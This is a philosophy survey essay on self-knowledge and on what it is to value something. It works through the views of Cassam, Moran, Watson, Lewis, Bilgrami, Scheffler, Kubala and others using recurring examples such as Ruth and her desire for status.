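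The rakehell's mistake is to treat his shame as a fact about himself while he is still making up his mind how to feel. Katherine doesn't do this. She wants to know whether the desire is there, and she isn't using its presence to talk herself into it or out of it. Most people who learn about themselves from evidence don't misuse it as the rakehell does.

### Cassam's claim that nearly everyone infers

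The right-hand column of the table may contain far fewer people than it seems. Cassam defends *inferentialism*, the view that people know their own attitudes mainly by inferring them from evidence. The inference can be so fast and effortless that they don't notice it. Someone who "just knows" what she wants would then differ from Katherine only in how obvious the inference is.

Cassam limits the view to standing attitudes, the ones a person still has when she is asleep. Katherine can know what is passing through her mind by some means other than inference, and infer the desire from that. This limit avoids an obvious regress, in which she could know each attitude only by inferring it from another attitude she already knew.

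One of Cassam's arguments works by elimination, using a list of options from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. People must know their attitudes by inference, by inner observation, or on the basis of nothing. Cassam rejects inner observation earlier in the book. He rejects "nothing" because self-knowledge can take attention, some people are better at it than others, and everyone sometimes gets it wrong, all of which would be strange if self-knowledge rested on nothing. He also gives everyday examples, such as someone who asks a waiter for champagne and realises, as soon as she has spoken, that she wants a vodka martini.

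On this view, even Moran's method is inferential. Someone who considers the reasons and concludes that she ought to believe in the dog must still assume that she believes what she ought to before she can conclude that she does believe in it. Moran's defenders may say that she needs no evidence because she has made up her mind, and so is the author of her belief. Cassam compares her to a factory worker who makes model Buckingham Palaces with 27 windows each. The worker may know without looking that a model has 27 windows, but only because she knows the design and that her models usually come out as intended.

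The comparison doesn't quite fit. The worker ends up with a model on the bench, and she can count its windows. Ruth thinks about the neighbours and concludes that they have a dog, but this doesn't produce a further thing that she needs to check. On the version of Moran's view that O'Brien thought closest to his own, her conclusion already is the belief.

Cassam's experimental argument uses a 1959 study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. They randomly assigned 60 students to three groups and gave all of them long, repetitive tasks. They paid students in one group a dollar each, and students in another twenty dollars each, to tell the next student that the tasks had been enjoyable. The third group told nobody anything. The students who got a dollar later rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than those who got twenty, whose ratings did not differ significantly from the third group's.

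The psychologist Daryl Bem explained this by supposing that the students observed themselves much as a stranger would. Twenty dollars was reason enough to say that a dull task was fun, but one dollar wasn't, so a student who had said it for a dollar inferred that he must have meant it. Cassam acknowledges that Bem's theory is controversial among psychologists, but thinks it shows that knowing one's attitudes from one's behaviour is neither absurd nor far-fetched.

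If Bem is right, the students inferred their attitudes from their behaviour, but it is much less clear that they knew them. Because the assignment was random, there is no reason to think the one-dollar students had enjoyed the tasks more than anyone else while doing them. So they either misjudged how much they had enjoyed the tasks or formed a new opinion while explaining themselves. The experiment supports the claim that people make such inferences, but it also gives some reason to doubt that these inferences yield self-knowledge.

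Cassam expects inference to be a key source of knowledge of one's character and values too. If he is right, it is not unusual that Ruth learned from her record that she cares about prestige. Many people who value loyalty or independence may have learned this about themselves in the same way, and been pleased.

### Alienated by reason

Cassam answers the charge that inferred self-knowledge is alienated by arguing that, although people can infer attitudes they can't endorse or make sense of, it doesn't follow that inferred attitudes are always like that. Katherine, for example, can endorse and make sense of the attitude she infers.

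Cassam also tries to turn the charge around by changing Katherine's story. In this version, she has no children, has never envied her friends who do, and doesn't see herself as suited to motherhood. But she worries that she will one day regret not having a child, and she persuades herself on various grounds that she ought to have one. After rehearsing these reasons often enough, she comes to want one. Cassam thinks this desire could feel alien to her *because* it comes from her reasons and doesn't fit her sense of who she is.

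This works only if her reasons are of the right kind. "I may regret it later" is a reason to have a child in roughly the way it is a reason to buy travel insurance, and someone can accept it without seeing anything appealing in a child. If that was her reasoning, she endorsed a decision but not the desire. If she had instead spent a week with her niece and come to think there was something marvellous about bringing up a child, her new desire might surprise her and take some getting used to, but it is harder to see why it would be alien. Cassam's example shows that a person can reason herself into a desire and feel distant from it, but not that she would feel distant if she had come to find its object worthwhile.

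In a 2015 critical study of Cassam's book, Matthew Boyle again argued that inferentialism leaves people unacceptably alienated from their own attitudes. He also argued that philosophers who emphasise transparency needn't attribute as much rationality to human beings as Cassam supposes they do.

Cassam's discussion of Katherine helps show why one might agree with Boyle. After inferring that she wants a child, Katherine can consider whether there is good reason to have one. If she changes her mind, Cassam says, she will "need evidence to know that this is what has happened". This is often true of desires. Someone can decide that a second child would be a mistake and have to wait and see whether the longing goes away. Needing such evidence about a belief would be very odd, and would mean that something had gone wrong. If Ruth learned that the spaniel was only visiting and concluded that the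 neighbours had no dog, she would not then have to watch herself at their gate to find out whether she still believed they had one.

So inferentialism fits desires better than beliefs. A person who had to infer *all* her attitudes would be badly off, because she could never take her own conclusion as telling her what she thought. But that is far from showing that inferring one particular desire alienates her from it.

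### Mr A and the pathologies of avowal

*Avowal and Unfreedom*, Jonathan Lear's 2004 commentary, describes Mr A, a patient who finds betrayal everywhere. Mr A is doing badly even though he endorses his attitude and knows it by avowing it. If Moran is right about what the analysand lacks, someone who meets both conditions should be doing well.

Suppose that a friend cancels lunch because she has flu, and Mr A concludes that she has dropped him for someone better. If she had come, he would have concluded that she didn't care whether he caught it. If someone asks him whether he feels betrayed by her, he will think about her behaviour rather than his own, as the Transparency Condition requires, and say yes with complete conviction. Moran agrees that this is avowal. For him, "the whole problem" is that the world of betrayal Mr A lives in takes the place that the world ordinarily has when someone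 avows an attitude.

Moran contrasts this with what he calls the Hollywood version of treatment. A man suffers a trauma in childhood and grows up with fears and compulsions that make no sense to him. Then a knock on the head, or a situation like the original one, makes him remember the trauma. He puts the old fear into words and is free of it. Moran thinks this is a fantasy. People can be fully aware that a particular drink is a temptation they should resist and still drink it, so there is no reason to expect awareness of a buried fear to be more effective.

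Being able to avow an attitude may be only the start of a longer struggle. A skilled neurotic can use avowal like any other sophisticated skill, and a long, angry, rambling rant can count as an avowal. Moran therefore accepts that there are "pathologies of avowal". He still holds that moving from attributing an attitude to oneself to being able to avow it is *necessary* for the kind of self-consciousness that talking cures depend on, even if it isn't sufficient for a cure.

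Moran could also have said that Mr A isn't properly avowing his attitude. Moran says that avowal gives a person knowledge of her attitude only if her reasons really do determine it. With Mr A, the influence seems to run the other way. He starts out feeling betrayed, and the feeling determines what he will accept as a reason. His verdict on the friend with flu was bound to agree with his feeling about her. But Mr A can't tell this apart from proper avowal by thinking about his friends, because he would go through the same steps as someone whose friends really had betrayed him.

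Evidence about himself might help Mr A. His sister could point out that he has said the same thing about his last four friends and two employers, which would give him reason to suspect that his sense of betrayal has more to do with him than with them. Taking this theoretical stance would be an improvement for him, because it would weaken his commitment to an attitude he endorses far too readily. The analysand already takes this stance toward her feeling, which may be one reason she can be fair to Tom.

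### What each view says the analysand lacks

Lawlor (2008), in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes*, makes the general case for such evidence with two examples about belief. In one, Owen comes away from a conversation irritated. He later recalls his associate's posture and tone of voice, and concludes that he believes the man was being dismissive. He bases this conclusion on the associate's conduct, which is evidence that the man *was* dismissive, and on his own irritation, which is evidence that Owen believes it. If Owen could find nothing wrong with the associate's conduct, he might say only, "I felt he was, but I can't say why."

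Owen belongs in both columns of the table, and a good deal of ordinary self-knowledge may too. When the two kinds of evidence agree, he has no reason to keep track of which one he is using. The two conflict for Cora, who has every reason to think that blue-eyed people are as intelligent as brown-eyed people, and sincerely says so. But she reacts badly to blue-eyed people and treats them as inferior. If she tried to work out what she believes by considering her reasons, she would get it wrong. Lawlor concludes that Cora can discover her prejudice only from its effects, and that unless she does, she probably can't begin to become the person she wants to be.

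(It is debatable whether Cora has a prejudiced *belief* or only a set of ugly reactions. Lawlor says it is a belief. Either way, Cora is better off knowing about it.)

Lawlor would therefore find nothing wrong with the analysand's knowledge. She has found out something true and important that she couldn't have discovered by thinking about Tom. Lawlor agrees that nobody should expect the discovery to make the feeling go away. Cassam would also deny that the evidence is the problem. He would say that if her knowledge is alienated, it is because she can't identify with the feeling or make sense of it. Even if she could, she would still have learned of the feeling by inference.

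For Moran, the analysand relies on evidence because she can no longer settle what she feels by making up her mind about Tom. Boyle's criticism of Cassam suggests a similar view, since it implies that inferentialism would put everyone in a position too much like hers. Finkelstein would say instead that she has lost the ability to express her feeling by saying that she has it, and that whether she thinks Tom deserves it is a separate matter.

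Katherine's case shows that evidence alone doesn't alienate a person from her attitude, and the daughter's case shows that a lack of endorsement alone doesn't either, at least not in the analysand's way. Finkelstein's account best explains the difference between the analysand and the daughter. Both agree that they have no grounds for complaint, but only the daughter can speak from her feeling. Moran has still identified something that both lack, which is a feeling that changes in response to reasons. Another daughter might stop being angry when she heard about the two offers of the piano, but this one stays just as angry.

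It makes a practical difference which of these the analyst is trying to restore. For the analysand to avow the feeling in Moran's sense, she must come to think that Tom did betray her, and perhaps he didn't. Otherwise the feeling has to go. On Finkelstein's view, there is an earlier and more modest sign of progress. The analysand says that she feels betrayed by Tom, as she has often said before, but this time her voice shakes. She may still not believe that he betrayed her, since he was only six.

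Ruth might similarly open an envelope with a famous crest on it, feel a jolt of pleasure, and say, "Oh, I do love this." She would know that without her brother's evidence, and she could still think that prestige is worthless.

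## Whether a person can hold a value she does not endorse

The analysand's feeling of betrayal contains a claim about Tom, and if that claim is false, her feeling is mistaken. Ruth's concern for prestige isn't mistaken in the same way, because she can want to work for a famous firm without believing anything false about famous firms.

Values also last, because a value has to show up across many situations, whereas someone can feel betrayed for just an afternoon. Forgetting Tom's wedding was a symptom of the analysand's feeling, and she could have had the feeling without forgetting. Ruth's choice of the duller job at the more famous firm may be more than a symptom. If valuing prestige partly consists in making choices like that one, her brother has observed part of her valuing it.

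A more extreme version of her case shows where philosophers disagree. Suppose Ruth has stayed at the famous firm for eleven years and has turned down two jobs that were more interesting but at places nobody had heard of. She rents a dark flat at a prestigious address. When a colleague won an industry prize, she slept badly for a week. Her conduct suggests that she cares most about status, but she sincerely ranks her friends and useful work first and leaves status out. Her brother has persuaded her that something in her pursues status, but not that status is worth pursuing.

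### What a yes leaves open

Under the obvious counterpart of the Transparency Condition for values, a person would answer whether she values status by asking whether status is worth valuing. But Moran's examples of a stick of gum and a trip to Geneva suggest that a yes wouldn't settle whether she values it, since he could find both worth wanting and want neither. Even when a desire responds to judgement, he says, judging its object desirable "would hardly carry the subject very far toward desire itself".

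A person can likewise judge something valuable without valuing it. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, mentions the Icelandic sagas, which a person can judge valuable without having any feeling for them or ever reading one. People have limited feeling and time, but they can in principle judge any number of things valuable. Ruth thinks lifeboat crews, string quartets and the restoration of peat bogs are valuable, but she doesn't spend her evenings on any of them. There is nothing wrong with that, though there would be if she had concluded that the neighbours owned a dog and still didn't believe it.

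The question also does not produce a ranking. Ruth might find ten things worth valuing and still learn nothing about which she would give up last.

Even if people can fail to value what they think is worthwhile, perhaps they can't value what they think is worthless. A person could then learn that something isn't one of her values by judging it worthless. Ruth relies on something like this when she considers status, finds nothing worthwhile in it, and says that it can't be one of her values. Philosophers who hold that valuing something requires endorsing it would accept this inference.

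### Valuing as judging good

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) wanted to explain how people can act intentionally without acting freely, as some addicts seem to. He noticed that "what a person most wants" can mean either what she desires most strongly or what she values most. When these differ and she acts on the desire, her own will keeps her from getting what she values most.

Watson takes the distinction from Plato, who held that reason judges what is good and that this judgement moves people to act, whereas for Hume reason works out how to satisfy desires that come from somewhere else. So Watson treats valuing something as thinking it good. Later in the essay, he adds that a person's values are the ends and principles she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life.

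In one of his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. In another, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both want to do something they see no value in, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

A person can be equally estranged from a desire that lasts for years. Watson contrasts a celibate, who thinks sex has some worth but celibacy has more, with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The celibate thinks he gives up something worthwhile by abstaining, while the other man thinks he loses nothing.

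So we can ask Ruth what she would lose by moving to an obscure firm. If she says "Nothing, though I'd mind terribly," then on Watson's account she desires status but doesn't value it. He allows that the desire gives her a kind of reason, because frustrating it would make her miserable. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire. She could do that by satisfying it, but Watson also suggests tranquilizers and cold showers.

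Ruth might think status is worth a little and still pursue it a great deal. Watson suspects this case is more common, since people can usually find some merit in what they want. Ruth would then value status slightly but desire it far more than she thought it was worth, and she would be right to deny that it mattered most to her.

Watson later abandoned part of this. Kubala quotes him as writing in 1987 that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", although people can judge a thing good without being moved by it. Ruth's peat bogs are such a case, and they show that judging something good isn't *sufficient* for valuing it. But her verdict on status depends on whether it is *necessary*, and the peat bogs don't bear on that.

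*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a more damaging criticism. If a person's "rational" values really are rational, there should be persuasive reasons for holding them and for ranking them above what she merely desires, and Watson offers no criteria for such reasons. Ruth may have absorbed her contempt for status from her parents as unthinkingly as she absorbed her appetite for it. If so, it isn't obvious why the contempt should count as her value and the appetite only as something that happens to her. Asking her in a cool moment won't help, because she could sincerely hold a contempt she had inherited.

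### Wanting to want

David Lewis's account doesn't require Ruth to judge anything good. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1989) defines values, roughly, as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) reports that Lewis defines valuing something as desiring to desire it.

Lewis wanted a conceptual connection between value and motivation, so he made valuing a kind of desire. An ordinary desire is not enough, because an addict may long for a drug, hate longing for it, and see no value in it.

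By this definition, Ruth doesn't value status if she would be glad to find that she no longer wanted it. But a young barrister with no ambition might wish she had some because her ambitious friends seem so alive. If she wants to want status for its own sake, the definition oddly implies that she already values it, even though she has never tried to get any.

Views on which valuing something requires an attitude toward one's own desires face another problem. If a gardener loves her garden and worries about it during frosts, it would be strange to deny that she values it, even if she has never thought about her own desires. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, avoids this problem by treating valuing as a *first-order* attitude, directed at the garden itself rather than at the gardener's desires. This attitude underlies stable tendencies to feel, act and deliberate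 in certain ways.

Lewis could reply that his account requires only that the gardener would want to go on loving her garden if asked. This seems fair, but it doesn't help show that Ruth values status, because when asked, she wants to be rid of her desire for it.

### Commitments that a person can fail to keep

Akeel Bilgrami, in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), distinguishes two kinds of beliefs and desires, dispositions and commitments. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in certain ways. A person has a *commitment* if she is prepared to criticise herself and try to do better when she fails to live up to it, so such a failure doesn't show that she lacks the commitment.

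Ruth can therefore be committed to her friends even though she dropped the beekeeper, as long as she is ready to reproach herself for it. Her drive for status, however, is only a disposition. Suppose she forgets to enter for next year's industry prize. If she were committed to status, she would think she had let herself down. Instead, she feels a pang that she thinks is ridiculous.

Bilgrami treats self-deception in the same way. The self-deceived person does have the commitment she avows, but she misses a disposition that conflicts with it. On this view, Ruth was right all along about what she valued, and her brother corrected her only about what motivated her.

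Bilgrami's distinction between commitments and dispositions may seem similar to Rey's two kinds of jade, and Moran objected to Rey that two such different things can't conflict. Bilgrami, unlike Rey, has an answer, because on his view a commitment includes a requirement on the person's dispositions. Whatever disposition made Ruth drop one of her friends therefore conflicts with her commitment to them.

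It also stops her from claiming values too easily. If Ruth only shrugs when her brother brings up the beekeeper, she has no such commitment to friendship, however warmly she talks about it.

### Huckleberry Finn on the raft

On all three accounts, then, the brother has found a desire or a habit rather than a value. A character in a novel is the hardest case for these accounts.

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slaves are property and that helping one escape is stealing from the owner. His conscience torments him, and he decides to turn Jim in. He sets off in the canoe to do it, meets two armed men looking for runaways, and finds himself telling them that the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong, though he suspects he would have felt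 just as bad if he had done right.

Jonathan Bennett, in a 1974 essay, took Huck's inability to hand Jim over to be a conflict between a bad morality and natural sympathy. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck is moved by more than sympathy. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she points out that during their journey Huck has listened to Jim's hopes and fears, and has apologised to him after a cruel trick. He has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, without concluding that his own moral beliefs are false. When he can't hand Jim over, he is responding to the facts that would make it wrong to do so. Arpaly argues that he deserves moral credit for this, even though he believes he is acting badly.

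Arpaly's argument is about moral credit and doesn't need a theory of valuing. But it seems natural to say that Huck values Jim, or Jim's freedom, and this is hard to justify on any of the three endorsement accounts. Huck doesn't judge it good to help Jim escape. He wishes he had the strength to give Jim up, so he doesn't obviously want to want to help him. And he criticises himself for failing to hand Jim over, but never criticises himself for having intended to do so.

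If Huck has only a desire and not a value, it is the same kind of thing as the squash player's urge to smash his opponent's face. But that urge depends only on the fact that the opponent is winning, whereas Huck became less able to betray Jim as he got to know him.

A defender of endorsement should reply that Huck endorses more than he admits. He likes Jim and has promised not to tell on him. He does not judge that helping Jim is "right", but by that word he means roughly what respectable people in his town would approve of. Later in the novel he tears up a letter that would have given Jim away, and decides that he will go to hell for it. By then he endorses what he is doing, even if he calls it wrong.

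This account works well for Huck's tearing up the letter but less well for the episode on the raft, because when he set off in the canoe he had thought the matter over and decided to turn Jim in.

It is easy to credit Huck with a value he won't admit to, because it reflects well on him. But a man might sincerely believe that nobody should own anybody, and still hand over a fugitive because he can't bear his neighbours' disapproval. Most people would readily say that his reputation mattered to him more than he admitted. If Huck can value what he believes it wrong to protect, then this man and Ruth can value what they profess to despise.

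Ruth doesn't share Huck's credit, which depends on his having responded to good reasons. She would closely resemble him if it turned out that she stayed at the famous firm because she could see, without ever having said so, that people there did better work. But if she would stay however shoddy the work became, as long as the firm remained prestigious, she is responding to status itself. That may be enough to count as valuing status, but it isn't admirable.

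### Caring without approving

Agnieszka Jaworska's "Caring and Internality" (2007) gives a more general account of attitudes like Huck's. To care about something, in her sense, is to have a structured set of emotions, emotional tendencies and desires centred on it. A mother who cares about her son is glad when he does well, afraid when he is in danger, and sad when he is gone. A person can care about something without judging her own attitudes. Jaworska thinks young children can care in this way, although they have no idea of justifying what they feel.

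Whether Ruth cares about status then depends mostly on her emotions. Her brother's evidence is largely about her choices, which can mislead. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, where a person tends to try to get it, from wanting it in a fuller sense, where it genuinely attracts her. Ruth's eleven years at the firm show the behavioural kind, and she may have stayed out of inertia. Her sleepless week after a colleague won a prize is better evidence of the fuller kind. If she also feels hopeful before a shortlist comes out and feels small beside people with grander job titles, she very probably cares about status in Jaworska's sense.

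It doesn't follow that she values it. In an earlier article about people with Alzheimer's disease, "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), Jaworska connected valuing something with thinking it would be a mistake to stop wanting it. Ruth would think she was making progress if she stopped wanting status. So Jaworska's work supports the brother if he says Ruth cares about status, but much less if he says she values it.

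If he does insist that valuing is just caring of this kind, addicts pose a problem for his view. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who hates his craving for a drug and always struggles against it, but always gives in. This man's hopes and fears may centre on the drug as steadily as a mother's centre on her son. He is elated when he has some and frightened when his supply runs low. Yet it would be perverse to tell him that the drug is one of his values.

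The best reply is that caring about something involves concern for how it fares. The mother wants her son to flourish even if she never sees him again, whereas the addict wants heroin only for what it does to him.

This reply creates a problem for the brother because it makes it less clear whether Ruth values status. She wants to have status herself, not to see it flourish in the world, and she would be no happier if her colleagues had more of it. In this respect her concern is more like the addict's than the mother's. Many uncontroversial values, such as one's own independence, are also like this, so the comparison doesn't prove that Ruth doesn't value status. But a theory that relies on this reply to exclude the addict needs a further reason to include Ruth.

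### Values that nobody has pointed out yet

In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Valerie Tiberius explains what it is for a life to go well in terms of what people value. For her, valuing something in the full sense involves a fairly stable pattern of desires, emotions and judgements about it. A person can have much of this pattern without recognising it, and a friend may notice it first.

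Suppose a teacher has always described her job as a way of paying the mortgage, but she stays late to help weak pupils, rewrites her lessons every summer, and dreads retiring. She has never asked herself whether teaching is worth caring about, so she has made no judgement that would count against her valuing it.

Ruth has asked herself about status and rejected it as a value. Her desires and emotions form part of a pattern that her judgement doesn't fit. Tiberius's account explains why this is bad for her, since she can neither pursue status wholeheartedly nor leave it alone. But it doesn't give her brother a reason to say that she values status in the full sense. The teacher's case shows that people can have values they have never recognised, but a different argument is needed to show that they can have values they *reject*.

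### Scheffler's four conditions

Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing" (2010) combines elements that the other accounts keep apart. Kubala sets out the four conditions that he thinks necessary for valuing something for its own sake:

1. The person believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances.
3. She tends to experience these emotions as merited.
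4. She tends to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when she deliberates.

A woman who values going to the opera thinks it is worthwhile. She is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She isn't embarrassed by either reaction, and when she plans her month, she treats a new production as a reason to keep an evening free.

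Ruth clearly meets the second condition and fails the first. She also fails the third, because she thinks it absurd to lose sleep over someone else's prize. The fourth is harder to judge. When she turned down the two interesting jobs, she told herself it was because of the pension. If status influenced her decision without ever coming up in her deliberation, it is a stretch to say she treated it as a reason.

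Scheffler makes every condition necessary, so strictly speaking Ruth doesn't value status. But she comes much closer than someone who meets none of the conditions, and it seems reasonable to extend his account and say that she *partially* values it.

Kubala thinks that Scheffler asks too much, and argues from the case of Rafael. Rafael believes that professional sport isn't valuable. He thinks athletes earn more than their usefulness to society justifies, supporters invent rivalries that occasionally turn violent, and spectators are mostly wasting their time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European Cup. He starts watching matches in pubs, reads up on the German players, and talks about football with his friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and feels that the result merits his disappointment. At first he doesn't notice that he values football. When someone points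 it out and asks whether following the sport is a worthy pursuit, he still says no.

If Rafael values football, the first condition isn't necessary, and people can value what they don't think valuable. One might answer that he values the excitement of the tournament rather than football, and thinks the excitement is good because it brings people together. His friends could check this by seeing whether he still watches matches once the tournament is over. One might also say that Rafael believes deep down that football is valuable, but the only grounds for ascribing this belief to him are his emotions and behaviour, so the belief would explain nothing that they don't already explain.

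A similar question is whether Ruth values status for its own sake. Perhaps all she ever wanted was for her father to stop looking down on her. Kubala suggests a test for such cases: if someone values a thing only as a means, she would give it up without any sense of loss once she could get the same benefit another way. Suppose Ruth's father tells her, convincingly, that he has always been proud of her. If she moves to the obscure firm within the year and never thinks about the famous one again, she valued status only as a means.

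Ruth differs from Rafael on the third condition, which Kubala keeps. Rafael isn't ashamed of his enthusiasm and sees no reason to change, whereas Ruth is embarrassed by her bad week. So even someone convinced by Rafael's case should say that Ruth, as described, falls short of valuing status. If her colleague's prize had felt to her like a real injury, something anyone in her place would mind, while she still said that prizes are worthless, she would have Rafael's attitude to football and would value status without thinking it valuable.

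### A pattern, or something behind it

Part of the disagreement is about what holding a value consists of. Jahn and Beck describe Barak, who has long been a devoted partner to Abby. He becomes severely depressed, stops making an effort when there is tension between them, hardly reacts to her good or bad news, and no longer gives her needs any special weight. He still says, sincerely, that he values their partnership.

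On the *surface-account*, to value something is to have the characteristic dispositions to a sufficient degree. These cover what a person does, feels, and takes into account when she deliberates. Barak has lost nearly all of these dispositions, so on this account he no longer values the partnership. On the *layer-account*, valuing is a mental state that represents the thing as valuable and normally causes the dispositions. Barak may still be in that state, and his word is evidence that he is.

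Ruth is the reverse of Barak, because she has the dispositions of someone who values status but disowns the value. On the surface account, she probably does value status. One objection is that she is doubtful on the dispositions related to deliberation, and someone who lacks a whole class of the dispositions may not hold the value. But a surface theorist can also say that she values status to some degree.

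The layer-account gives no quick answer, because Ruth's conduct is evidence that she represents status as valuable, while her denial is evidence that she doesn't. Jahn and Beck discuss a similar puzzle about a teacher who says that girls are as good at mathematics as boys but consistently overrates the boys. Some philosophers suppose that she has two conflicting representations, one that produces what she says and another that produces how she treats her pupils. If Ruth is like this, she has a state that represents status as valuable, and her sincere denials come from a separate state that conflicts with it.

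Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts. They think the choice depends largely on what we want to use the concept of valuing for. A surface concept helps people predict one another, and it makes excuses harder, since nobody can be sure of her own values until she has looked at how she lives. A layer concept could give a deeper explanation of why she lives that way.

Ruth's brother wants to know what she will do when the next famous firm calls, and for that purpose he can reasonably say that she values status. But Ruth is trying to decide what to tell the firm, and learning that she has a settled tendency to say yes doesn't give her a reason to say yes. Values in Watson and Bilgrami's sense are supposed to give her such reasons, so status isn't one of her values in that sense.

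In this section, Ruth pursues status above everything else and has strong feelings about it, but she finds those feelings absurd and sincerely denies that status is worth pursuing. The verdicts below apply to Ruth as described here.

| Account | What it takes to value something | Does Ruth value status? |
|---|---|---|
| Watson in 1975 | Judging it good | No; she desires it |
| Lewis | Desiring to desire it | No; she would like to lose the desire |
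| Bilgrami | Readiness to criticise oneself for falling short of it | No; she has a disposition |
| Scheffler | Belief, emotion, a sense that the emotion is merited, and reasons for action | Strictly no; partially, if valuing comes in degrees |
| Kubala | Scheffler's conditions without the belief | No, unless her feelings about status seem merited to her |
| Tiberius | A fairly stable pattern of desire, emotion and judgement | Partially; her judgement conflicts with the rest |
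| Jaworska | For caring, emotions and desires that centre on it; valuing takes more | She cares about it, but probably doesn't value it |
| Arpaly's reading of Huck, extended to valuing | Responding to the thing itself, whatever one believes about it | Yes, if status itself is what moves her |
| Surface-account | Enough of the characteristic dispositions | Probably yes, at least to a degree |

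## What it means for a value to be one's own

Suppose Ruth accepts that, on at least some of these accounts, she values status. She can still say, "Perhaps I do, but that value isn't *mine*." People say the same about tempers and cravings, and they can mean at least four things by it.

If Ruth says the value isn't her own, she could mean that it isn't part of her psychology, or that she doesn't have to answer for it. She could mean that she doesn't identify with it, or that she feels estranged from it. Or she could mean that it isn't what she stands for, so other people have no right to treat it as if it were. Her brother's evidence about jobs and beekeepers is highly relevant to whether the value is part of her psychology, but barely relevant to whether it is what she stands for.

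### Thoughts from a television presenter

An attitude is part of a person's psychology if it helps explain what she feels and does, whatever she thinks of it. Rey's "central" attitudes belong to people in this sense, and so does a craving that an addict hates.

Some people with schizophrenia seem to deny that some of their thoughts are their own. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a patient who said that the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, came into her mind, and that he flashed them onto it like a screen. Psychiatrists call this symptom *thought insertion*. It interests philosophers because the patient knows what the thoughts are without observing her own behaviour, which is ordinarily possible only with one's own thoughts, yet she insists that they are Andrews's.

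On the usual analysis, the patient recognises that the thoughts occur in her mind but has no sense of being the one who thinks them, like someone who can tell that her arm is going up but not that she is raising it. Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome argued in 2009 that this understates what she lacks, because she typically neither *owns* the thoughts nor is their *author*. Owning a thought includes being willing to ascribe it to oneself, while being its author involves being able to back it with reasons. People own many ordinary thoughts without being their authors. Katherine didn't decide to think "have another" beside her son's crib, and she couldn't have justified it, but it never occurred to her that somebody else was thinking it.

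(The presenter isn't really thinking in her head, of course. The thoughts are part of her psychology whatever she says about them. "Ownership" here is about how she relates to them.)

The analysand owns her feeling of betrayal, since she readily ascribes it to herself, but she isn't its author, because she can't find anything in Tom's conduct to support it. This helps explain Moran's remark that what she has learned might as well be about the voices in her head. A woman who hears a voice calling her neighbour a thief can report what it says and still wonder whether he is one, just as the analysand can report her feeling and still wonder whether Tom betrayed her. Hearing the voice or having the feeling doesn't commit either woman to anything, and neither can make it go away by deciding whether the man did wrong.

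In other ways the two cases are nearly opposites. A person who hears voices doesn't need an analyst to tell her so, but she takes them to be someone else's, while the analysand had to learn of her feeling from evidence and accepts that it is hers. The analysand's feeling also conflicts with her own verdict. If a person hears a voice say that Tom is a traitor while she thinks he is innocent, she is no more inconsistent than if someone else had said it. So Moran's comparison is fair only as a description of how little the analysand can do with the information.

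### The forgotten birthday

The philosopher Angela Smith opened a 2005 article on responsibility by describing how she forgot a close friend's birthday and rang to apologise when she realised a few days later. She hadn't chosen to forget or meant to hurt anyone, but neither she nor her friend doubted that she was responsible. Trakas, in *Mnemonic agency?*, writes that blaming people for forgetting is common, at least in Western societies, such as when someone forgets their mother's birthday. She points out that people blame those who forget as if they could have acted differently, although none of them forgot on purpose.

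Smith thinks the blame makes sense because what a person remembers usually reflects what matters to her. If she had forgotten the birthday because of a concussion, her friend would have had nothing to complain about.

Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that a person is morally responsible for something if it is connected with her judgements about what is worth doing or caring about, in such a way that it makes sense, in principle, to ask her to justify it. Smith calls this *answerability*. Nobody is answerable for her height, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, not a justification. People are answerable for most of their beliefs, desires and emotions, and for many things they fail to notice. A person who is answerable for something has done wrong only if it breaks a moral norm.

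Smith discusses the case of George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary despite her increasingly forceful hints that she would like something else. He presumably never decided that her tastes were unimportant, but Smith still holds him answerable because his conduct shows how little weight he gives them.

This matters for Ruth because Smith doesn't require a person to endorse, or even be aware of, the judgement her attitude reflects. Someone may sincerely hold egalitarian views and still treat an applicant's race as a reason not to hire them. Smith thinks it makes perfect sense to ask that person for a justification, since what people avow doesn't settle what they treat as reasons. Similarly, Ruth can't answer the beekeeper's question about why she stopped ringing him by saying that status isn't one of her values.

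Smith discusses David Shoemaker's case of George and Martha, in which the mother of a serial killer judges her son worthless but can't stop caring about him. Shoemaker argues that asking her to justify her love would be pointless, yet the love shows something about who she is. He thinks an attitude can therefore reflect on a person morally even if she can't answer for it. Smith replies that a mother who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again presumably wouldn't feel this way. The mother's love depends on what she and her son have been through together, and Smith thinks this history gives her reasons to love him.

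But the history might only *cause* the love, and the mother might offer it as a reason afterwards only because someone asked. Smith considers evidence from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people often make up justifications for moral reactions they have already had. She answers that a quick reaction can contain a judgement about what matters, but admits that neither examples nor experiments have yet settled whether it does. Ruth's case is easier than the mother's because Ruth's choices vary with the firm's fame, which is something a person could treat as a reason.

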